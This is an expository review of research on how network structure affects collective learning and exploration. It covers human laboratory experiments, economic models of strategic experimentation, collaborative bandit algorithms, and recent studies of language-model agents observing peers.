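Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, got a result that contradicts Lazer and Friedman's. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 had 15 rounds to search a map for the most rewarding spot. Each player saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours on one of eight networks, which He and colleagues later reused with AI language models.

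Groups beat people who searched alone, because good finds spread. The map had features that theorists expected to favour slow networks, but groups with shorter network paths beat groups with longer ones.

A shortage of time probably doesn't explain this. On the slowest of the eight networks, players were 3.9 links apart on average, so a discovery that neighbours copied at once would reach most of the group in about four rounds. That leaves most of the game for a slow network to show its advantage.

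Mason and Watts instead attributed the result to how individuals chose between exploring and copying. These choices depended on the network, on the height of the highest peak relative to the others, and on strategic considerations, since a player can leave the searching to her neighbours. In both their experiment and Lazer and Friedman's simulation, groups that explored more did better in the long run, but the players in the experiment, unlike the simulated agents, explored more on the fast networks.

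Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) proposed in *Facts and Figuring* that clustering, the degree to which a person's neighbours are linked to one another, reconciles the two results. Suppose Ann has three neighbours who all watch one another. When one finds a decent spot, the other two copy it, and Ann sees three people in the same place. If her neighbours instead watch six other people between them, she is more likely to see them in different places. Shore and colleagues suggest that people more readily adopt a solution that several neighbours seem to agree on.

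Mason and Watts held the number of links constant, and their fast networks were less clustered than their slow ones. Lazer and Friedman's complete network, by contrast, is as clustered as a network can be, and their line has no clustering. In both studies the less clustered network did better.

The proposal doesn't fit the rest of Lazer and Friedman's results, though. Their star-shaped network has no clustering, but it behaved much like the complete one. Replacing some local links with random shortcuts, which doesn't make a network more clustered, led their simulated players to worse solutions. Clustering may well affect how much people explore, but path length also matters independently for simulated players who always copy the best.

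### Searching one step at a time

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, followed Lazer and Friedman's model much more closely. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics to build models that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. A solution was a choice of which of 14 variables to include, so each of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 solutions works like a string of 14 binary digits.

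In each of 15 rounds, a participant either added or removed one variable or copied a neighbour's whole solution. If a change lowered the score, the program restored the old solution. Brackbill and Centola's interface offered copying only when a neighbour had a better solution. Participants therefore could not break the best-action rule by moving to a worse solution, but they could decide when to copy and which change to test.

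Each of the eight trials compared two groups that had the same problem and the same starting solutions. One group worked on a complete network, and the other on a ring in which each person saw the two nearest people on each side. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of 20. People on the complete network saw only the four best solutions in their group, so people on both networks saw four solutions. In a group of ten, the average path length is 1.0 link on the complete network and 1.7 on this ring, a much smaller difference than between Lazer and Friedman's complete network and their line.

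After the first round, the average solution was 69% better on the complete network than on the ring. By the end, the ring was ahead in all eight trials, on both average and best solution. If the network made no difference, one type of network would be ahead in all eight trials about 0.8% of the time. The ring's best solution was on average 20% better than the complete network's. Four of the eight rings reached the best possible solution, and no complete network did.

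Participants explored equally often on the ring and complete networks. On the complete network, 64% copied the best available solution in the first round and then searched from the same place. People on the ring were more spread out, so they found 36% more solutions with the same amount of exploring. By round 8, 58% of people on the rings already held a better solution than the best one in the matching complete network.

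Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, studied a problem in which some solutions only become available after earlier discoveries. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in Montpellier worked in groups of six (24 groups), and each had 72 trials to improve a remedy for a virus.

A remedy combined three ingredients. Players started with six ingredients. One combination of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, and B1 led to B2 and then B3. Remedies scored higher with each step along a path, but the best ones needed both A3 and B3.

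In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone's remedies after each trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and members of a pair saw only each other's remedies, except on two occasions when the pairs exchanged members, according to the review *Collective minds*. These exchanges began at trial 36.

| | Fully connected groups (12) | Partly connected groups (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 6 | 11 |
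| Found B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Found both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both went on to combine them. The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials. Once a group had reached A2 or A3, anything made with B1 scored lower, so a player who switched paths would have had lower scores for several steps. Isolated pairs could advance along different paths, and a visitor could then bring a pair the results of a path it had never started.

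This works only if the pairs happen to choose different paths. If each pair were equally likely to take either path, all three would take the same one a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. Three of the five partly connected groups that failed did so in this way.

Derex and Boyd warn against too much isolation. Their players could learn a remedy just by seeing it, but real skills are hard to pass on, and a small, isolated group may lose them. They expect an intermediate level of contact to be best outside the laboratory.

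### Seeing others every third round

Contact can also vary over time while the network stays the same. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, players who looked at one another less often did better in the long run. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested this with people in groups of three.

Players looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map, a task known as the travelling salesperson problem. The problem has many local peaks, and a player cannot improve a route one leg at a time, because any valid change alters at least two legs. Each group had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds per map. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes every round, in others every third round, and in others never.

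In another set of trials, the program also saved each player's best route so far, which the player could reload with one click. Without this feature, players saw only the route they had drawn in the previous round.

| Contact | Different routes tried per group, no storage | Groups that found the shortest route, no storage | Groups that found it, with storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 21.4 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
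| Every third round | 27.5 | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 30.5 | 44.1% | 38.1% |

Without storage, groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route 15 percentage points more often than groups with constant contact, and their average route was just as good. That gap is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences such as which map the group had, but there is much stronger evidence that their best routes were shorter. Their small lead over groups with no contact could be chance. The groups with no contact had clearly worse average routes, however, because players with poor routes had nobody to learn from.

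Bernstein and colleagues also counted how often a player was close to success, meaning that the player had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs correct and no one in the group had found the shortest route. With constant contact, players were close in 18.5% of rounds but improved their routes in only 2.9% of those rounds. With intermittent contact, they were close in 10.6% of rounds and improved in 8.9% of those. Players were therefore close and then improved in about 0.5% of all rounds with constant contact and 0.9% with intermittent contact. Constant contact brought more people near the answer, but they then stopped trying different routes.

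Storage let players keep their best solution and drop the rest, as Lazer and Friedman's players always do. It improved the average route but cut the number of different routes by 20% to 29%. With storage, intermittent contact no longer had an advantage. A player's own best solution affected her much as a neighbour's good solution did, since both gave her a reason not to look for a different route.

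### Facts and theories

Slow or sparse contact helped in these experiments because it kept solutions varied. Close contact helps in another way when a group must gather information before it can solve a problem. Shore and colleagues tested this by giving groups of 16 people 25 minutes to work out the attackers, target, place and time of a fictional terrorist attack.

The answers were spread over 69 to 83 clues, some of them useless or misleading, and a typical question took about five clues to answer. Each person started with two clues, could search for more once a minute, and could pass clues to neighbours. They could also see the answers their neighbours had entered. They earned 15 cents a minute for each correct answer but did not find out during the game which answers were correct. They therefore saw their neighbours' choices but not the payoffs, while players in both models see both.

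The researchers ran 51 games on four networks. The first had four tightly linked cliques of four people. The second, a hierarchy, had similar cliques in a centralised arrangement. The third, the rewired network, replaced some of the links inside the cliques with shortcuts, and the fourth was a ring. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates for a group playing its first game on the first set of clues.

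| Network | Links | Clustering (0 to 1) | Searches per different clue found | Different answers proposed | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques | 28 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 27 | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Rewired cliques | 29 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 16 | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

Shore and colleagues concluded that clustering helps a group explore facts but discourages it from exploring theories. People in a clique knew which clues the others had and wasted fewer searches on them. They also saw one another's answers, copied them more often and proposed fewer different ones. Among those who copied, people in clustered positions were more likely to copy a wrong answer.

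The comparison between the cliques and the rewired network is the most useful, because they have almost the same number of links. The ring has far fewer, so its poor results may have little to do with clustering. The cliques' advantage in finding facts was more in how much they searched than in how many different clues they found. Dividing the estimated number of searches by the number of searches per clue gives about 65 different clues for the rewired network and the ring and 67 for the cliques, so every type of group found most of the clues.

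The cliques earned the most, even though they considered fewer theories. In this task, a person with enough clues could often work out the answer, so duplicated searches probably lowered earnings more than considering fewer theories did. Shore and colleagues suggest that groups share raw information widely but keep their working theories to themselves while they gather it.

### Pooling guesses in larger networks

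The experiments closest to Bala and Goyal's Royal Family leave out payoffs. In one, by Choi and colleagues, each person received a private hint and made a guess, then repeatedly saw her neighbours' guesses and revised her own. They compared three large networks: one with random links, one made up of communities with few links between them, and one that combined local links with a few celebrities whom everyone could see.

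The Royal Family network was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus, while the network of communities was more likely to leave people disagreeing. Both patterns match a simple rule in which people move towards the average of the guesses they see. Suppose an ordinary person sees the guesses of five royals and two neighbours, as well as her own. If only the royals guess wrong, 62.5% of the guesses she sees are wrong, so she and everyone else in her position move towards the wrong answer.

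This experiment tests how people pool guesses, not how they behave in a bandit problem. The group gets no evidence beyond the hints, so people who agree on a wrong guess are like bandit players who have wrongly settled on the safe action and get no new evidence to correct them.

A more recent laboratory experiment by Agranov and co-authors found that networks with a single person linked to everyone often did poorly, even when most of the private hints were right. They attribute this partly to the participants, who reacted too weakly to what they saw and imitated others too little, and partly to the network, since even fully rational people would fail with some combinations of links and hints. Bala and Goyal's players would almost certainly learn on a large star, because they keep receiving new payoffs and don't have to interpret a fixed set of hints correctly.

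Sparse networks can also make it harder for people to agree. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, gave people with shared goals noisy local information and asked them to coordinate on the correct action. Groups succeeded less often in larger networks with fewer local links and unevenly distributed information, because small pockets of people held on to wrong beliefs. Differing beliefs help a group search for a solution, but here they kept the group from agreeing on one that some members already had.

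### Do people follow either model's rule?

People often copy successful neighbours, but less consistently than the best-action rule requires. If Brackbill and Centola's participants had followed the rule exactly, everyone on the complete network would have copied the best solution in the first round, but only 64% did. Derex and Boyd's players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases.

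People also learn from solutions worse than their own, which Lazer and Friedman's players ignore. In Bernstein and colleagues' groups with intermittent contact, even the player with the best route improved most in the rounds when she could see the others' routes. Those routes were longer than hers overall but contained correct legs that hers lacked, and she made her own route more like them. With constant contact, the others' routes contained fewer such legs because the players had already copied one another.

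This is closer to the full-history rule, under which players still learn from poor results. But Bala and Goyal's players use those results to update their beliefs about a few actions, whereas these players combined parts of other people's solutions with their own.

People also combine copying with inventing. In *The effects of peer information on problem-solving in a networked group*, Wisdom, Song and Goldstone (2008) had groups play a puzzle game for 24 rounds, with scores after each. When players could easily tell how good others' ideas were, they built mainly on their own and imitated others productively. In a later experiment, *Innovation, imitation, and problem-solving in a networked group*, Wisdom and Goldstone (2011) again found that people gained from seeing others' guesses and that groups did more than push their members to conform. Group size affected both strategy and performance,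 but not linearly.

It is harder to tell whether people are myopic. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups look myopic, since they stayed on one path and never went back to try the other. But nobody had told them that the two paths could be combined, so a player who planned ahead might also have stayed on one path. Mason and Watts's players sometimes gave up a known payoff to try a new spot, and they weighed strategic considerations, which a purely myopic player would not do.

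In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the payment scheme removed most of the conflict between exploring and exploiting. Players earned 50 cents for each round in which they drew the shortest route and nothing for a near miss. A player who had not yet found the shortest route therefore lost no money by trying something different.

None of these experiments has people choose among a few actions with random payoffs, as players do in Bala and Goyal's model. They therefore provide no direct evidence on how often people in a network give up a better action after a run of bad results, or on whether arranging them in a ring makes this less likely.

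### Why the experiments disagree

Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to differences between the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could move to any spot at any time, so one lucky try could free a group that had settled on a low peak. In Derex and Boyd's task, a player had to make several discoveries in a row, none of which rewarded someone already far along the other path.

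| Experiment | Can one try reach the best solution? | Cost of a failed try | Who did better in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Watts | Yes, any spot on the map | That round's payoff | Groups with short paths |
| Brackbill and Centola | Only if it is one change away | One round, because the program restores the old solution | Groups with longer paths |
| Derex and Boyd | No, it needs earlier discoveries | That trial's score | Partly connected groups |
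| Bernstein and colleagues, without storage | Yes, any route | Nothing, unless the player already has the shortest route | Groups with intermittent contact |

The difference in tasks explains why a fast network did Mason and Watts's groups little harm, but not why they did better on it. This explanation doesn't fit the 2008 guessing game, where players could also choose any number but cliques still helped when the problem needed broad exploration.

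Participants' behaviour must explain the rest of the difference between the two experiments' results. Mason and Watts's players could decide freely when to explore, and those on less clustered networks explored more. Brackbill and Centola's participants explored equally often on both networks, so the networks differed only in how widely participants were spread over the possible solutions, which favoured the ring. But because the experiments differ in both the task and the participants' freedom to choose when to explore, we cannot tell from comparing them how much each contributed.

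Barkoczi and Galesic proposed that such conflicts come from differences in the copying rule, since only the majority copiers in their simulation did better on fast networks. Shore and colleagues suggest that people adopt a solution more readily when several neighbours share it. If so, Mason and Watts's players behaved partly like majority copiers, which would explain why they did better on fast networks. Brackbill and Centola removed this influence by showing participants how good their neighbours' solutions were but not how popular, and their groups did better on the slow network. In the simulation in *Copy or collaborate?*, the best network also depended on whether members copied finished solutions or worked on them together, as Shore and colleagues' participants did when they exchanged clues.

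## What changes when players explore on purpose?

Among myopic players, a learning failure is permanent because nobody has a reason to return to the neglected action. Valuing information gives a player that reason, so she gives up on good actions less often, though she still does so sometimes. How much less often depends on how far ahead she looks and whether she can rely on others to experiment.

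The lone player who starts 65% confident in the new action quits at a tally of minus two if she is myopic, and so abandons the better action 44% of the time. If she instead maximises her total payoff over all future rounds, counting each round as worth 10% less than the one before, her best plan is to continue until the tally reaches minus four, which happens with probability (2/3)⁴, or 20%. If she discounts by only 1% a round, she continues until minus seven, and the risk falls to 6%. The risk never reaches zero, because after enough failures the payoff she expects to lose on another trial exceeds the discounted value of what she might learn from it.

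### Leaving the trials to others

When two neighbours can see each other's results, each learns as much from the other's trials as from their own. Each would therefore like to play safe while the other keeps trying the new action. Economists call this game strategic experimentation. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed it in 1999 for players who all see one another's actions and payoffs, and found two opposing effects. Players free-ride, so the group tries the uncertain action less than it would if everyone aimed at the highest joint payoff. But a player may also try it because good results would encourage the others to try it, and she could then learn from their trials.

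Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps studied a simpler version in 2005. A good action produces successes at random moments, and a bad one never produces any. A single success shows everyone that the action is good, so players have no reason to experiment just to encourage others, but they still free-ride on each other's trials. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, they gradually stop trying the action as their confidence falls. Each player has an extra reason to hold back, because neighbours who see her try and fail become less confident and produce less information for her.

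Free-riding also appears in practice. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) cites several studies in which farmers experimented less with new crops when they could learn from others. It also cites work on the shale gas industry, where rules that forced firms to disclose their chemical inputs increased learning between firms and reduced innovation. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, showing that more connections spread knowledge faster but lead players to produce less of it, and under some conditions leave everyone worse off.

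### Experimentation on a network

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn extended the problem from the complete network to other networks. A new technology is either good or bad, and all players start with the same confidence that it is good. At every moment, each player chooses how much costly effort to put into trying it. As in the 2005 model, only a good technology ever produces successes. Players see their own and their neighbours' successes but not their neighbours' effort. They care about the future and use Bayes' rule in full.

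A player who sees a success knows the technology is good and uses it from then on. Until then, the lack of success slowly lowers everyone's confidence. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn proved that each player's best response is to try at full effort up to some cutoff time and then stop, resuming only if a neighbour succeeds. Pausing and resuming without news is never better, because a player who will make a trial anyway gains by making it sooner.

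In one of their examples, a success pays 4, effort costs 3 per unit of time, a good technology yields one success per unit of time on average, and the discount rate is 0.5. A player who knows that the technology is good earns a net 1 per unit of time forever, which is worth 2 today. A myopic player tries the technology only if 4 times her confidence exceeds 3, which means she must be more than 75% confident. A lone player who plans ahead adds the future gain of 2 to the value of a success, so she keeps trying until her confidence falls to 3/(4 + 2), or 50%.

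Suppose that everyone starts 70% confident that the technology is good. Myopic players would never try it. A lone player who plans ahead starts with odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the odds are multiplied by e^(−t) after t units of time without success. She stops when they reach 1, after 0.85 units. A good technology produces no success in that time with probability e^(−0.85), so she gives up on a good technology 43% of the time.

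On a complete network, the last player to stop expects no more news from the others, so she faces the same decision as a lone player and stops at 50%. Whatever its size, the group makes the same total effort as a lone player, 0.85 units, so each of a hundred players contributes 0.0085 units. They split the effort and reach an answer almost at once, but they also miss a good technology 43% of the time.

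On an infinite line, each player sees only her two neighbours. She tries the technology for 0.18 units of time, then stops if she has seen no success. Some player always succeeds. Her neighbours see it and start trying again, and when they succeed, their own neighbours follow. Everyone eventually learns that the technology is good, but the news takes about one unit of time to cross each link.

In a large star, the central player sees everybody's successes and doesn't try the technology until one of the others has succeeded. The outer players try it for 0.13 units each and then rely on her successes for news. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also allow several central players, each linked to everyone, while the rest see only the central players. At 70% confidence, everybody learns if there are at most three central players. With more, the outer players expect good news so soon that they try too little,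 and some good technologies go undiscovered.

The table gives the results for very large networks, calculated with Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's formulas. The last column is the expected lifetime gain of the worst-off player.

| Network | Chance that a good technology is missed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lone player | 43% | 0.39 |
| Line | 0% | 0.80 |
| Star | 0% | 0.95 |
| Random links, moderate density | 0% | 1.20 |
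| Ten central players | 10% | 1.20 |
| Complete network | 43% | 0.80 |

If everyone learned the truth immediately, the gain would be 1.40. In equilibrium the worst-off player cannot get more than 1.20, because somebody has to run the trials, and a player who expected more than 1.20 from her neighbours would wait for them to do it. The line and the complete network give the same gain, because news always arrives on the line but takes too long, while on the complete network it arrives quickly or never.

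Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn proved that, in large random networks and in networks with a centre, players produce less information in total as the network gets denser, and that the players' gain rises with density up to a point and then falls.

In a random network, whether more links help depends on how long news takes to travel between two typical players. At 70% confidence, a player would still experiment herself if she knew she would have to wait at least 0.31 units of time to learn the truth. News takes at least that long if players have no more than about 3.2 × ln(I) links each, where I is the number of players. That is roughly 22 links among a thousand players and 45 among a million, although the theorem is exact only in the limit. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn suggest a practical test. If a farmer would experiment even though she knew that some distant farmers had already succeeded, the network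 is sparse, and improving communication tends to help. If she would wait for their news, the network is dense, and further links may do harm.

### Set against Bala and Goyal

Two of Bala and Goyal's findings still hold when players plan ahead. Beliefs settle down, and players on a connected network end up agreeing. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn mention that Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille proved this agreement more generally.

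Bala and Goyal's myopic players never try an action they all think inferior, but players who plan ahead may try it and learn that it is better. Planning ahead also makes groups more persistent. If everyone in a complete network starts 90% confident in a technology, myopic players stop using it when their confidence falls to 75%, and they miss a good technology one time in three. Players who plan ahead continue until their confidence falls to 50% and miss it one time in nine.

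In Bala and Goyal's model, early failures by the Royal Family can make the whole society drop the better action. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out that the players in their model would recover, because some ordinary players succeed early on, a success is conclusive, and the news then spreads along the line. Planning ahead doesn't explain the difference, since myopic players who were confident enough to try the technology would recover in the same way. Bala and Goyal's Proposition 4.1, which relies on equally strong good news, already covers this kind of case.

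A hundred of Bala and Goyal's players on a complete network almost never abandon the better action, because all of them complete a full trial before anyone sees a result. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's players, however, can stop at any instant, so a larger group stops sooner. Zollman's simulations and their model both favour sparse networks, but a larger population solves the problem of players abandoning the better action only in Zollman's simulations. Farmers commit a field for a whole season, so they are closer to Bala and Goyal's assumption. The good-news assumption and continuous timing make Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model solvable, and it is unclear how much of its result about density would hold with noisy payoffs like those of the lone player.

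### What a neighbour's choice reveals

Bala and Goyal's players ignore what their neighbours' choices reveal. In the earlier example of A, B and C in a line, a fully Bayesian A would have inferred C's success from B's decision to keep trying the new action. If B had stopped, A would have known that C had failed. On a longer line, A must also work out what C inferred from the choices of C's other neighbour, and so on. B, knowing that A is watching, may also choose an action to influence what A believes. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn avoid these complications by hiding players' effort from their neighbours, but players must still make some inferences. On their line, the longer A waits, the more likely it is that B has seen C succeed and started trying again, but B's continued lack of success suggests the opposite. If the technology is good, these two effects cancel exactly, and A's estimate of the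 chance that B is trying stays at 16%.

In another group of models, players see only one another's choices and have nothing to explore. In Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, no action adds to the private hints that players start with, so the question is instead whether their choices spread those hints. They do in every equilibrium on a large connected network if nobody watches more than a fixed number of others and, whenever one player watches another, a chain of limited length leads back. The Royal Family violates the second condition, and the network with a king at its centre violates the first.

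In *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, by Huang, Strack and Tamuz, every player gets a new private hint in each round, whatever she does, so everyone eventually learns the truth and the question is how fast. If each hint is right 90% of the time, no network lets players learn more than ten times as fast as they would alone. A society of 1,000 players thus wastes at least 99% of its information. Brandl (2025) proved in *The Social Learning Barrier* that the slowest learner faces such a limit under any strategies, including ones that a planner designs for the group. If a player almost always takes the right action, her choices can reveal little about her hints. Brandl notes that free-riding does not cause this limit. These players keep getting evidence but fail to pass it on, unlike a bandit group that has settled on the wrong action and no longer produces any.

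### An algorithm that keeps exploring

Computer scientists have mostly asked how players should behave, not how self-interested ones would. Kolla, Jagannathan and Gopalan (2016), in *Collaborative Learning of Stochastic Bandits over a Social Network*, had in mind cases such as a set of linked servers that recommend products to users and share results only with neighbouring servers. They adapted a standard algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. Each player goes through these steps:

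1. In the opening rounds, she tries every action once.
2. For each action, she takes the average of all the results seen in her neighbourhood and adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / s), where t is the round and s is the number of those results.
3. She takes the action with the highest total, and repeats from step 2.

Her bonus is like the one the optimists use in the queue of newcomers, but it also grows slowly with time. If she stops seeing results for an action, its bonus keeps rising until she tries it again, so she never abandons any action for good.

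The bonus also limits how often she tries an inferior action. Let Δ be the gap between its average payoff and the best action's, and n the total number of rounds. Once she has seen 8 ln(n)/Δ² results for the inferior action, its bonus is at most Δ/2. Its observed average is then very unlikely to be more than Δ/2 too high, so its total stays below the best action's true average, and she leaves it alone. Each of her trials of it costs Δ, so a lone player loses at most about 8 ln(n)/Δ. For a network, Kolla and colleagues proved that

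total regret of all players ≤ C × [sum over inferior actions of (8 ln(n)/Δ + Δ)] + b

Here b does not depend on n, and C depends only on the network. Each player stops trying an action once she has seen enough trials of it. C measures how many trials the group may need before everyone has seen enough, as a multiple of the number one player would need alone.

| Network of m players | C |
|---|---|
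| Complete | 1 |
| Ring | m/2, rounded down |
| Star | m − 1 |
| No links | m |

On a complete network, the whole group needs no more trials than a lone player. In the other three cases, C is the size of the largest set of players with no links between them, since each of these players may have to learn on their own.

Kolla and colleagues also derived a lower bound on regret, which on a ring is proportional to m/3, the number of locally independent players. In Bala and Goyal's model, these players protect society from failure. Players who never stop exploring don't need this protection, and separate neighbourhoods only make them duplicate each other's exploration.

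Celis and Salehi (2018), in *Lean From Thy Neighbor*, analysed essentially the same algorithm from one player's point of view, with neighbours who may behave in any way. For each inferior action, her regret is at most

the largest value over time of [2α ln(t)/Δ − Δ × (neighbours' trials of it so far)], or zero if that is negative, plus α/(α − 2)

where α sets the size of the bonus, and α = 4 gives Kolla and colleagues' version. Each trial that a neighbour makes early enough therefore saves her one of her own. If a neighbour explores at random slightly more often than ln(t)/t of the time, her regret stops growing altogether. If her neighbours always take the same action, she gains little. This player free-rides in the sense that she explores less when others explore more, but she always resumes when their trials run out.

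### Why a star is expensive

A star's value of C is almost as high as it would be if the players had no links, even though news can reach anyone in two steps. Suppose there are two actions, which succeed 70% and 50% of the time. The central player sees everybody's results, learns within a few rounds which action is worse, and stops taking it. From then on, each outer player sees only the better action's results from her, and has to try the worse action hundreds of times herself to reduce its bonus.

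Kolla and colleagues simulated this case for 100,000 rounds and counted how often players took the worse action:

| Players in the star | Central player | Each outer player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 448 |
| 25 | 33 | 486 |
| 100 | 1 | 514 |
| 350 | 1 | 513 |

With 100 players, the group loses about 10,200 successes in total. Kolla and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond UCB. On a large enough star, it affects every rule under which a player soon stops taking an action she knows is worse and her neighbours cannot lead her into poor choices.

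The outer players waste trials because they learn only from payoffs. They could also learn which action is best from the central player's choice, since she would not have dropped an action without good evidence. Kolla and colleagues therefore proposed a rule called Follow Your Leader, in which the central player runs the algorithm on all the results she sees and everyone else repeats what she did in the previous round. For the 100-player star, their bound on the total loss is about 555 successes.

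The rule extends to any network if leaders are chosen so that every other player is linked to at least one of them. Regret is then at most proportional to the number of leaders. A ring of 30 players needs ten leaders, while C for the original algorithm is 15. Finding the smallest set of leaders is computationally hard, but fast approximate methods exist.

Following a leader is safe only if the leader explores. In an example from Kolla and colleagues, the first of three players in a line copies the second, who copies the third. If the third always takes the worse action, so do the others. Bala and Goyal's Royal Family is dangerous for the same reason, since its members are myopic and can abandon a good action after a few failures.

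Exploring players all find the best action in the end, so the network determines how much payoff they give up while learning. A network on which they give up a lot need not be one on which myopic players fail. On a large star, for instance, myopic players almost never settle on the wrong action, as the earlier example with 1,001 players shows.

### Language models that can see one another

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) had ten AI language model agents play a bandit with 25 actions for 100 rounds, each for its own reward. In some groups, agents could not see one another's play. In others, an agent could look up one peer's latest action and payoff in each round. Each lookup used part of a fixed text allowance that the agent also needed for making its own choice.

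Jha and colleagues first checked that observing peers could increase reward. A version of UCB that chose whom to observe as well as which action to take got about 26 more total reward per agent than UCB alone. The three language models they tested, all small by current standards, benefited much less. Seeing peers changed total reward by +1.5% for Qwen3-14B, +4.0% for Ministral-3-14B and −20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. None of the three did clearly better than solo agents at the same cost.

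In 93% of comparable cases, the action that a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found alone, so copying bad actions was not the problem. But groups of GPT-OSS agents tried far fewer different actions than solo agents did, much as Lazer and Friedman's players do on a complete network. Some Qwen agents also spent so long deciding whom to observe that they used up their text allowance before acting, and completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% without peers. Jha and colleagues then forced agents to try an untested action in a random 15% of rounds, and separately reserved half of the text allowance for acting. Neither change made the groups with peers outperform the solo agents.

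Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play six games, including a bandit, for 20 rounds. They added between 0 and 90 one-way links at random; with 90, every agent could see all the others. A link showed a neighbour's past choices but not its payoffs, and each agent also got an anonymous summary of the group's last result. In the bandit, the group's payoff tended to rise with the number of links, though not at every step. They also compared four layouts with 40 links each, including one with hubs and one with two clusters joined by a bridge, and the layout made almost no difference. In a game that rewards free-riding on others' contributions, however, groups did best with no links.

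Language models may be insensitive to the layout partly because they converge so fast. In He and colleagues' map search, which placed 16 agents on Mason and Watts's eight networks, the models chose a spot close to a neighbour's last one in 77% to 86% of cases after the first round, against 54% for people. By the last round, the agents were two or three cells apart on average, while people were still about ten apart. The models' copying was also less selective. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how much it earned was 0.25 for models under the default instructions, 0.69 for people and almost 0.9 for the statistical search programs. Those programs, which build exploration into their rule, came within one point of the highest payoff in 91% to 99% of games, and the default models did so in 25% to 54%.
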